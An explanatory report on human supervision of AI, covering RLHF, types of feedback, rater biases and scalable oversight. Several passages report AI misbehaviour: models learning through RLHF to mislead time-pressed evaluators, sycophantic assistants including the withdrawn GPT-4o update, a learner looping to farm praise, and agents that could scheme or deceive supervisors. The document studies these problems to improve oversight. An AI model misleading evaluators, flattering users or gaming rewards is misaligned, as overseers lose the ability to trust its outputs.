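# Human supervision of advanced AI and the correction of supervisors' errors

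## What is external oversight, and what do human supervisors supply?

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) defines AI alignment as the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Much of that effort depends on people, who write example answers, choose between a model's outputs, mark its mistakes and draw up rules for it. Developers use this input to train or check the model. Anything a person supplies for either purpose is a supervision signal. The supervisor is the person or group whose judgements steer or check the AI.

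External oversight is the steering and checking of an AI from outside, using signals from human supervisors. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for one half of alignment. The other half, which it calls "intrinsic", consists of dispositions within the AI that would lead it to behave well of its own accord. Most of the evidence about external oversight, though, comes from more practical work on how to use human judgements to train AI.

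Training signals also come from programs and other AI models. A program can often check the answer to a mathematics problem, and developers then train on the result. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), other AI models now write most of the example answers. Lambert finds a more mixed picture for judgements of which answer is better. Academic studies report that AI comparisons work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. People also remain necessary for establishing what the right answer is, and for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

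### From one comparison to a trained model

The best-known way to shape a model's behaviour with human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An early version, in 2017, trained software agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, established the three-stage recipe that Lambert treats as canonical.

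Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she can leave her lease early. Developers have already trained the chatbot on examples of questions with good answers, so it replies to her instead of continuing her text. It produces two answers. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is longer and neatly laid out, but it cites a notice period that does not exist in her country's law. A paid rater reads both and gives feedback only by clicking on one.

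Developers collect many such clicks and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a copy of the chatbot with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for each question and answer. Fitting it means adjusting it until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. For each pair of answers, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen answer scores one point below the other answer, that probability is 27% and the penalty is 1.31. If it scores one point above, the probability is 73% and the penalty falls to 0.31. The penalty depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it, and a high score does not mean that an answer is good. Lambert points out that the rater only preferred the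 chosen answer to the alternative, and both may have been wrong.

The rater has no part in the last stage. The chatbot answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The training objective in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also penalises the chatbot for drifting too far from the starting model. Developers need some such restraint because the reward model only approximates what people want, and enough optimisation against it will exploit its flaws.

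This is why small errors of judgement matter. If raters often choose answers like B because they look thorough, the reward model learns to reward length and layout, and the chatbot then produces more of both on questions no rater has seen.

### Other kinds of signal

Comparing answers takes little effort, since recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one, but each comparison conveys very little information. Researchers have therefore tried to learn from many other things that people do, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed interpreting all of them as choices. To learn from a choice, an AI needs to know which options the person had and what each would have meant for the AI's own behaviour. In a comparison, the options are explicit. When somebody switches a robot off, the other option was to leave it running, so the robot can infer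 that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do.

Their example is a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. The robot does not know how much its owner cares about keeping it off the rug, keeping the rug clean, or getting it to the far side. If the owner compares a path across the rug with a path around it, and both reach the far side, the robot can learn from her choice that she wants it off the rug, but nothing about how much she cares that it gets across. If she demonstrates a path herself, the robot can learn about all three, because she has implicitly rejected every other path, including those that dirty the rug or never reach the far side. If she pushes the robot to correct it midway, it can learn about staying off the rug and keeping it clean, but not about reaching the far side, because every corrected path still ends there.

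The richer signals are also riskier. A demonstration is informative only if the robot is right about the options the person was choosing from, and nobody has listed them. If an owner walked around the rug because a chair blocked the direct path, a robot that didn't account for the chair would wrongly infer that she prefers to avoid the rug.

| Signal | What the supervisor does | What it can convey | What it leaves out |
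|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two outputs | Relative quality, including qualities that are hard to put into words | The reason, the size of the difference, and whether either output is acceptable |
| Rating | Scores one output, for example from 1 to 5 | Whether an output is acceptable by itself | Which part earned the score; one rater's 3 may be another's 4 |
| Demonstration | Produces the desired output or behaviour | A complete solution, including its goal | What to avoid, and anything the supervisor cannot do herself |
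| Correction | Changes part of what the AI did | Where a fault lies and in which direction to move | Whether the untouched parts were good or merely escaped notice |
| Critique | Explains in words what is wrong | Reasons that may apply elsewhere | The exact change to make, which the AI has to work out |
| Written rule | States a general requirement | Guidance for many cases at once | Conflicts between rules, and cases the writer did not foresee |
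| Stop | Switches the AI off | That continuing was worse than stopping | What the AI should have done instead |

Other researchers have kept this approach and extended the list. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes descriptive feedback, in which a person assigns a value to a feature of a situation or action wherever it occurs. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same model of choice to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. For language models, developers still commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information.

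### How reliable is a choice?

People do not always pick the option they value more. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference in value between two options into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the values of the two answers to the person choosing, and β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably her choices follow the difference between them. If A is worth 1 more than B, she picks A 73% of the time when β = 1 and 55% of the time when β = 0.2. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows very large, her chance of picking the worse answer approaches zero. For more than two options, Jeon and colleagues give each one a probability proportional to exp(β × its value). They also derive the rule by assuming that a person settles, on average, for an option within some margin of the best one.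 A wider margin means a lower β.

The formula depends only on the product of β and the difference in value, so a 55% preference for A could come from an unreliable rater facing a clear difference or from a reliable rater facing a slight one. The version Lambert gives for training reward models omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, so the size of the scores also reflects how reliable the rater is.

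### Random error, systematic error and considered judgement

A low β describes random error, meaning mistakes that fall in no particular direction. More labels correct for it, but a lower β requires more of them. With β = 1 and a difference of 1, the majority of three independent raters picks the better answer about 82% of the time. With β = 0.2, it takes 101 raters to do about as well (84%).

Systematic errors push labels in the same direction, so collecting more labels does not correct them. Suppose that answer A on the lease is better than B by 1, as before, but that raters as a group unwittingly credit B with 2 extra points for its length. With β = 1, each rater now picks A only 27% of the time. A majority of three picks it 18% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost never does. The larger sample makes the wrong result more certain, and a reward model fitted to those labels would reproduce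 the bias. Lambert lists length among the known biases in preference data, along with formatting, the opening words of an answer, and agreement with what the user already believes.

Raters can disagree without any of them making an error. A landlord and a tenant may both fully understand two answers about a lease and still differ over which is more helpful. Ji and colleagues note that it may be hard for a single reward model to capture the values of a diverse society, and Lambert leaves open when developers should treat disagreement as noise and when as information.

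A single rater's expressed preference, even if sincere, can be a poor guide to her considered judgement, which is what she would judge with the relevant information, enough time and no distorting influence. If she chooses answer B and somebody then shows her that the notice period in that answer is made up, she will probably change her mind, and her new verdict will be closer to her considered judgement. How the screen presents the options also affects which one people choose, and preferences can shift over a long labelling session even though the mathematics treats every label as independent. It is unclear whether professional raters who work from a client's instructions report their own values or follow the client's.

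Considered judgement has its own weakness as a standard, since nobody can observe it directly. Researchers approximate it with experts, longer deliberation or a trusted answer key. These approximations work tolerably well for a point of tenancy law, but less well where informed people still disagree. Lambert cites some behavioural economists who doubt that people have stable preferences at all.

### External and intrinsic alignment

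Zeng and colleagues, most of them at institutes in Beijing, want external oversight to do more than collect such judgements. In their framework, people keep the final decision, while an automated system evaluates the AI's values, finds where they differ from human ones, explains the causes in terms people can understand, and makes targeted corrections. People use those diagnoses to improve the signals they supply. The process never ends, because human values change and the safeguards have to change with the AI's abilities.

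The intrinsic half would give the AI a sense of self, an ability to infer what others think and feel, and empathy, so that it works out what people want and cares about the result. Zeng and colleagues argue that neither half suffices. External rules and feedback cannot cover every failure. An AI that understands human minds well could use that understanding to deceive its supervisors, and in a moral dilemma its standard of justice might not match the priorities people would set. (They also hold that humans and very advanced AI should eventually shape values together.) Another reason to doubt that the intrinsic half could stand alone is that somebody would have to check from outside that the empathy was real.

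The external half includes an unusual aim, correcting human "strategic biases and inductive biases", though the paper defines neither term. A strategic bias is most naturally read as a tendency in what a supervisor rewards, when she intervenes and which examples she chooses. A trainer who praises every small step towards a goal, for example, may teach an AI that half the job is enough. An inductive bias is an assumption that a learner uses to generalise from limited examples. A supervisor who has seen a chatbot answer ten tax questions correctly may not check the eleventh, or may trust the chatbot on medicine. Every learner needs such assumptions, so a correction would have to target those that do not fit the case at hand.

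How an AI would do this remains open. Zeng and colleagues mention "self-correction and policy-conditioned belief" and, for the latter, cite research on assistance games, in which a person and an AI pursue a shared goal that only the person knows at the start. They offer no algorithm for correcting either bias and no experiment testing whether such correction can work, though they do cite earlier experiments with artificial agents for the intrinsic half. The aim is also hard to reconcile with leaving the final decision to humans. If the AI's correction of a supervisor takes effect without her consent, her decision is no longer final, but if it requires her consent, she can reject a correction she needs.

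### Why supervision gets harder

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the growing difficulty. A task can become too complex for even experts to label reliably, and a model can become so capable that experts can no longer find the flaws in its answers or tell which of two answers is better. The lease question takes a lawyer a few minutes, but a long research report or a large change to a program may take days to check, and a rater who has an hour will rely on what she can see quickly. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues also point to the pace, scale and opacity of modern systems, which can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unexpected ways.

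*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested people on tasks that resembled real oversight work, such as checking a factual claim, spotting a deceptive model or deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Without AI help, committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items, while Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, so the human judgements still contained information that the model's lacked. This share was relatively large on items about deception.

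These figures show that ordinary raters, even in committees, get more than a third of items wrong on tasks chosen because a screening model scored below 70% on them. They do not show that people and models are level in general, because Shi and colleagues deliberately selected those tasks and recruited their raters from an online work platform. They give the growing length and difficulty of judging model outputs as their reason for the study, but they did not measure that trend or compare successive generations of models.

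Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. Some methods split a hard task into easier parts. In others, an AI model writes critiques or applies principles that people have written, or two models debate and a person decides the winner. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) observes that most of these methods depend on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

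That idea is weakest where the answer is a matter of judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether an AI agent is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. A supervisor can break the question into parts, but one part will be how much weight to give a particular experiment, and experts may disagree about that too. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

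## Where do human supervisors go wrong?

Breaking a hard question into parts helps only if people judge the parts well. Voudouris and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), group the obstacles into five bottlenecks. People's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, and their attention is limited. They struggle to work out what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot reliably check work that exceeds their expertise. These bottlenecks overlap, so a rater may miss a false claim because its confident tone reassured her or because she does not know the subject, and her label looks the same either way. The cause still matters, because extra time helps a hurried rater far more than one who lacks the knowledge.

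### Biased and context-sensitive judgement

Psychologists have documented for decades that people's choices depend on things that should not matter. Adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and a number they have just seen can pull their own estimate towards it. People also tend to stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that the same distortions affect the feedback that trains AI systems. They add that researchers have rarely applied these psychological findings to judgements of open-ended text.

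*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how a chatbot's tone affects people's ability to spot its factual errors. The researchers gave several chatbots hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if expert in it. Paid online raters then marked which answers contained factual errors. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers carefully marked 300 of the answers themselves.

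| Instruction to the chatbot | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive and authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of what the researchers found. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' error rates are based on only about sixty answers per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance. The gap between the raters' and researchers' error rates is much larger, and it grew as the answers became more assertive.

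Overall scores have a similar weakness. When other raters scored answers from 1 to 5 by their own criteria, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether a confident tone made answers seem better or better answers seemed more confident.

Raters' first impressions on one criterion also affected their ratings on others. The study tested this by including some answers that belonged to a different question. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the question. The design of the rating form affected scores too. When raters went through a list of possible errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of raters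 who never saw the list.

Raters also reward agreement. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that several commercial assistants were sycophantic, meaning they tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recount in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the same study found that raters in existing preference data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. On some platforms the rater is also the user, so a sycophantic answer flatters the person scoring it. ChatbotArena, for example, collects votes from people who write their own questions and choose between two models' answers.

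The same paper summarises later theoretical work by Shapira and colleagues on when this preference would make a trained model more sycophantic. They conclude that training will make endorsement of the user's belief more common if, among the outputs the model already produces, those that endorse the belief tend to get higher scores from the reward model.

#### Could a rater's own state bias her labels?

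Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who label distressing material for long periods may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. A lasting change of this kind, which they call a rater state shift, would bias the labels if it affected many raters in the same direction. They have modelled this effect but not measured it. Their evidence that raters work under strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they do not know how often people who compare chatbot answers face similar conditions.

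In their model, a fraction f of labels come from raters in the shifted state, which raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ. Across all labels, the probability rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits those labels exactly will score the comforting answer higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

Reinforcement learning can enlarge this seemingly negligible effect. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The odds rise by 13% with λ = 1 and more than triple with λ = 0.1. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has published the real values.

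Shared working conditions would make the bias harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The average bias stays the same, but any estimate of it becomes much less certain. The most direct test would be whether raters' preferences drift as they see more distressing material. That requires records of individual raters, which AI companies and their contractors rarely release. If preferences stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis would lose much of its support.

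### Plural and contested values

Raters often disagree, and more on some questions than on others. Hosking and colleagues collected repeated judgements on 200 pairs of answers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.94 on whether a chatbot had refused to answer, but 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students with programming experience whether computer programs were correct. The correlation between different students' verdicts was 0.63.

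Those were questions of fact, so their answers do not depend on anyone's values. A disagreement rate alone therefore cannot show how much disagreement comes from people wanting different things and how much comes from mistakes. Studies that link labels to the people who gave them come closer to showing this. In work that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review, Sap and colleagues found that raters' beliefs and identities influenced which language they labelled toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models matched the judgements of Western, white, college-educated and younger people more closely than those of others.

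A standard reward model discards this information. Suppose raters choose answer A about the lease 60% of the time. They might all be nearly indifferent, each choosing A six times in ten, or 60% might be tenants who always choose A and 40% landlords who always choose B. The Bradley–Terry model fits both cases with the same difference in score, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the chatbot started out equally likely to give either answer, the formula above with λ = 0.1 implies that after training it would give A about 98% of the time. In the second case, the landlords' view would almost disappear from its answers.

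Another study from the same review, by Davani and colleagues, found that models which preserved individual raters' perspectives could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. Developers must still decide whose perspective should prevail in a given case. Voudouris and colleagues add that people's values depend on context and change over time, possibly through contact with AI systems, so even a perfect survey would go out of date.

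### Limited attention

Supervising an AI agent can be harder than rating a single answer because the agent produces a long stream of activity. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a user has to follow the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it selects, the instructions it passes to them and the content it produces. With so much to follow, people tend to rely on mental shortcuts, and they grow complacent about systems that usually work.

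AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* points to a related difficulty for people who audit AI systems for rare but serious failures. Nearly everything they review will be fine, which makes it hard to keep paying attention. If one action in a thousand is harmful, an auditor who approves every action without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time, so her overall accuracy will not show that she has stopped reading.

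People still do much of the work of supervising AI. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains. In 68% of the systems, the AI took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

How much human review a system needs can be hard to predict from its accuracy. The same paper cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, probably because some systems better indicate which outputs need checking.

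Supervisors can go wrong because they have too little time, as a study by Wen and colleagues suggests. In the reading half of the study, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two options was right, though an ordinary reader needs about 15 minutes just to read a passage of that length. Even before the model had any RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so people could do the task when they had longer than three minutes.

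Raters who are short of time check some features of an answer more carefully than others, and a reward model trained on their labels can learn the same imbalance.

### Limited counterfactual reasoning

Judging an action often means comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. If a chatbot advises the tenant to write to her landlord and he agrees to end the lease, the advice looks good, but whether it was good depends on what he would have done if she had waited or asked for something else. Voudouris and colleagues observe that people have to decide what is right without being able to predict all the consequences, and a supervisor judging an AI's choices is in the same position.

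Researchers can measure part of this problem with computer programs, because a correct program must also work on inputs that nobody has tried. Wen and colleagues first watched how their student evaluators checked programs. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers, while the benchmark that supplied the problems used about 34 tests per problem.

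The students' verdicts reflected this habit. They correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, but at only 0.49 with whether it was correct. The verdicts correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.63, which suggests that students agreed partly because they overlooked the same things. Adding more students with the same habits would not fix this. However, the students in the experiment had only ten minutes per program, so we can't tell whether they failed to imagine difficult cases or lacked the time to test them.

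### Expertise-limited verification

Some outputs are too hard for a supervisor to check even when she pays full attention. AISI gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. The students in Wen and colleagues' study knew Python, could run the programs, and earned up to $9 for a correct and confident verdict. They still misjudged 31.3% of the programs the model wrote before RLHF.

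The online raters missed most of the chatbots' factual errors at least partly because most of them did too little checking. They had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and could probably have found many of the errors with more work.

AISI asks whether non-experts could do better by relying on tone, confidence and other surface features, as people sometimes do when they assess human experts. The experiment with assertive chatbots is a reason for caution, because a developer can change a chatbot's tone with a single instruction. An AI assistant could also help raters, but they may follow its advice too readily or accept only advice that confirms what they already think.

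The problem is most serious when there is no known correct answer to check against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers AI agents that research whether other AI systems are safe, and argues that a person's approval of their output does not show that it is correct. In most fields, people discover their mistakes later and learn from them, but an overly optimistic safety assessment might come to light only after the developer has deployed a dangerous system.

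The same paper warns about combining evidence that shares a flaw. Suppose ten experiments each have a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as one in ten. A supervisor who cannot recognise the assumption may treat the ten results as overwhelming evidence that the model is safe.

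### When supervisors reward improvement

A supervisor's feedback can also mislead the learner because of her supervision strategy, even if she judges every action accurately. For instance, people who train animals often reward a small improvement at first and later withhold the reward until the animal does better.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people train software in the same way. They asked online workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. For the first two rounds, some workers watched a "bad" dog walk straight across the green squares, some watched an "alright" dog avoid them but take a detour, and others watched a "good" dog take the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

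The trainers scored each step from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise and treats). For the first step of that last round, trainers who had watched the bad dog gave an average of +9.8, those who had watched the alright dog gave −18.3, and those who had watched the good dog gave −10.8. All three groups saw the same step, so their feedback depended on what they had come to expect of the dog. Such feedback is called policy-dependent, a policy being the learner's current way of choosing actions.

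Praise is a reasonable way to teach. It shows the learner which direction to move in, and the trainer can stop praising a habit once the learner has acquired it. Problems begin when the learner tries to accumulate praise.

Suppose a robot starts three steps from its charging station. Its owner gives it 1 point for each step towards the station and 0 for each step away. If it walks straight there, it earns 3 points and the task ends. If it keeps stepping forward and back instead, it earns 1 point on each forward step. By the seventh step it has earned 4 points, and it can go on earning them forever without reaching the station.

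Learning algorithms usually give less weight to later rewards, but that may not solve the problem. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, walking straight to the station is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while going back and forth forever is worth 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26. The direct route is worth more only if rewards lose value much faster. At 50% per step, it is worth 1.75 and the loop 1.33. The owner could also give −1 for each step away, so that a round trip earns nothing overall, but she would have to punish every retreat as reliably as she praises every advance. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, earlier researchers had often seen loops of this kind when they treated human feedback as a reward to maximise.

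Their remedy is to treat feedback as a comment on the learner's current behaviour. They model it with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the expected total reward if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is Q(s, a) minus V(s), which is how much taking action a changes the expected reward.

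A learner might have three actions to choose from, worth 2, 6 and 10. If it nearly always takes the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +4 and deserves praise. Once it nearly always takes the best, the middle action has an advantage of about −4. The best action's advantage falls to zero as the learner adopts it, just as a trainer's praise tapers off.

The resulting algorithm, COACH, uses the trainer's feedback directly to make an action more or less likely, rather than maximising the total feedback received. In its simplest form, it would make the robot more likely to step forward wherever its owner praised that step. Stepping back would earn no feedback, so COACH would not reinforce it. MacGlashan and colleagues used a version of COACH to teach five behaviours to a physical robot that relied on noisy camera images.

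Human feedback arrives about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and trainers do not comment on every action, so the real-time version spreads each piece of feedback over several earlier actions. A step back could then receive part of the credit for the step forward that followed. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a later variant, E-COACH, still converges if feedback equals the advantage exactly. This holds because the advantages of the actions a learner would normally choose average out to zero, so feedback on later actions adds nothing, on average, to the credit for an earlier one.

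Real trainers do not meet that condition exactly. When the alright dog repeated its usual detour, the advantage of its first step was zero by definition, yet trainers gave it feedback of −18.3. They seem to have punished the dog for failing to improve. The experiment supports the general claim that feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour, but the mathematical guarantee does not automatically extend to the trainers.

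For chatbots, the problem would affect ratings more than comparisons, which record only which answer is better. A rater who has just read ten poor answers may give the next one 4 out of 5 only because it is better than those. If developers later combine her ratings with other people's ratings of a stronger model, the same number may stand for different levels of quality.

### What training does with these errors

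Wen and colleagues measured how RLHF affects human evaluators by having them judge outputs from the same models before and after training. They sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell the evaluators which version produced each output.

| Task | What RLHF rewarded | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Score from a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
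| Reading | Score from a reward model trained on ChatbotArena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first case, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. On the programming task, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. These comparisons include only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase cannot come from a change in how often the model was wrong.

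The models were small by the standards of 2024, with about seven billion parameters each, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. The programming reward only imitated human judgement, and the researchers based it on the students' testing habits. The experiment shows that ordinary RLHF can make a model's errors harder for people to catch, but we cannot infer from its figures how large the effect is in current commercial systems.

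On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

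Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It released the update because those users seemed to like it, and later called that decision wrong.

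## How can people be asked for better judgements?

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not why. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) cites an analysis by Cooper and Zafiroglu, who found that ChatGPT's feedback screen encourages simple, frequent comments on performance and discourages users from discussing answers with each other. A developer who wants to know more can ask raters a different question, even without giving them AI help.

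### Asking about parts of an answer

When a rater picks the better of two answers, she decides for herself how to weigh accuracy, tone, completeness and safety, and nobody can tell from her label how she weighed them. Labels from an AI model can hide a trade-off in the same way. *Helpful or Safe?* describes a test in which researchers used three reward models to rescore 500 random pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a popular set of AI-written preference labels. Two general-purpose models agreed with the original labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. A third, trained to score safety, agreed on only 45.2%, which is worse than chance. The labels seem to favour helpfulness over safety, which nobody could have seen from any single label.

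A rubric makes such weights explicit by listing the qualities that matter and having the rater judge each one separately. For the lease question, the qualities might be legal accuracy, coverage of exceptions, advice on what the tenant should do next, and good organisation. Suppose the short answer, A, earns one point for accuracy and one for the next step, while B, with its made-up notice period, earns one point for each quality except accuracy. With equal weights, B wins by 3 to 2. If accuracy counts for three points, A wins by 4 to 3. People still have to decide which weights are right, but they can now see them and argue about them.

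*Scaling Up AI Alignment* (Singh, 2026) considers rubrics promising because AI judges can apply them to large numbers of answers, and because developers who have a rubric no longer need to infer people's criteria from their comparisons. Singh adds that rubrics are not easy to get from people, and she offers no measurements of how well they work. Rubrics can also cause systematic errors, because if the person writing one forgets a criterion, every rater who follows it will ignore that criterion too.

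Hosking and colleagues found that a checklist can change how raters score, but raters must still do the checking themselves. For example, a checklist can remind a rater about the notice period, but she has to look it up.

Raters can instead grade the reasoning step by step. A right-or-wrong verdict on a ten-step solution conveys at most one bit of information. Marking the first faulty step, or reporting that there is none, distinguishes eleven cases and can convey up to about 3.5 bits. It also shows the learner where the reasoning went wrong, and it can reveal that a correct answer rests on bad reasoning. However, the rater has to follow every step, which takes time and may require more expertise than checking the final answer.

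*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* summarises a 2023 experiment that compared several of these options. The researchers collected good-or-bad verdicts, reasons chosen from a list and free text. Feedback on one component of the system improved learning more than feedback on the overall output, and combining feedback types worked best. This supports asking people about individual components, but we can't tell from such an old experiment how large the benefit would be for today's models.

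Written comments let people raise points that a form's designer did not think of. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses a survey called PRISM, in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries described how an AI should behave. Their descriptions averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished about 20 questions in 13 minutes. The paper therefore treats the answers as what was on people's minds, perhaps because of recent news, rather than their considered views. Longer comments would take more of the raters' time, and someone would still have to turn them into a training signal.

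### Feedback collection as survey design

Developers who use RLHF choose a group of people, ask them questions and combine the answers, much as survey researchers do. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that developers should meet the same standards as survey researchers but currently fall short in four areas. It is often unclear whether the questions measure what they are supposed to measure, which population the raters represent, how disagreements should be combined, and what the result means.

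The same paper compares RLHF to content moderation. Developers tell raters what counts as good behaviour before the raters see any answers, and the raters' labels then determine which outputs the model learns to produce or avoid. A reward model trained this way reflects the developer's rules as well as the raters' preferences. D'Alonzo and colleagues base their case on a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017. Those documents may omit much of what the company does, and they regard this lack of disclosure as part of the problem. Disclosure is incomplete elsewhere too. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

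Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. In 1964, the political scientist Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in two sets of ratings on a scale up to 100. In one set, PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

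The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. When one person rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for essentially the same help.

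The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half, so adding more raters would not simply average out these inconsistencies. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters were not necessarily right, though. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the pattern may come from people who rate nearly everything as very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

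Their more practical proposal is to build checks into the data. Developers can repeat a few items later, reword others and vary the order of the options. They can then respond according to what went wrong:

- If someone has no opinion, her answer should count for little or nothing. Survey researchers also offer a "don't know" option, which can change the distribution of answers considerably.
- If she forms an opinion on the spot and it depends on the wording, the developer can improve the question.
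- If she has a stable opinion that others do not share, the disagreement is real and the developer should preserve it.

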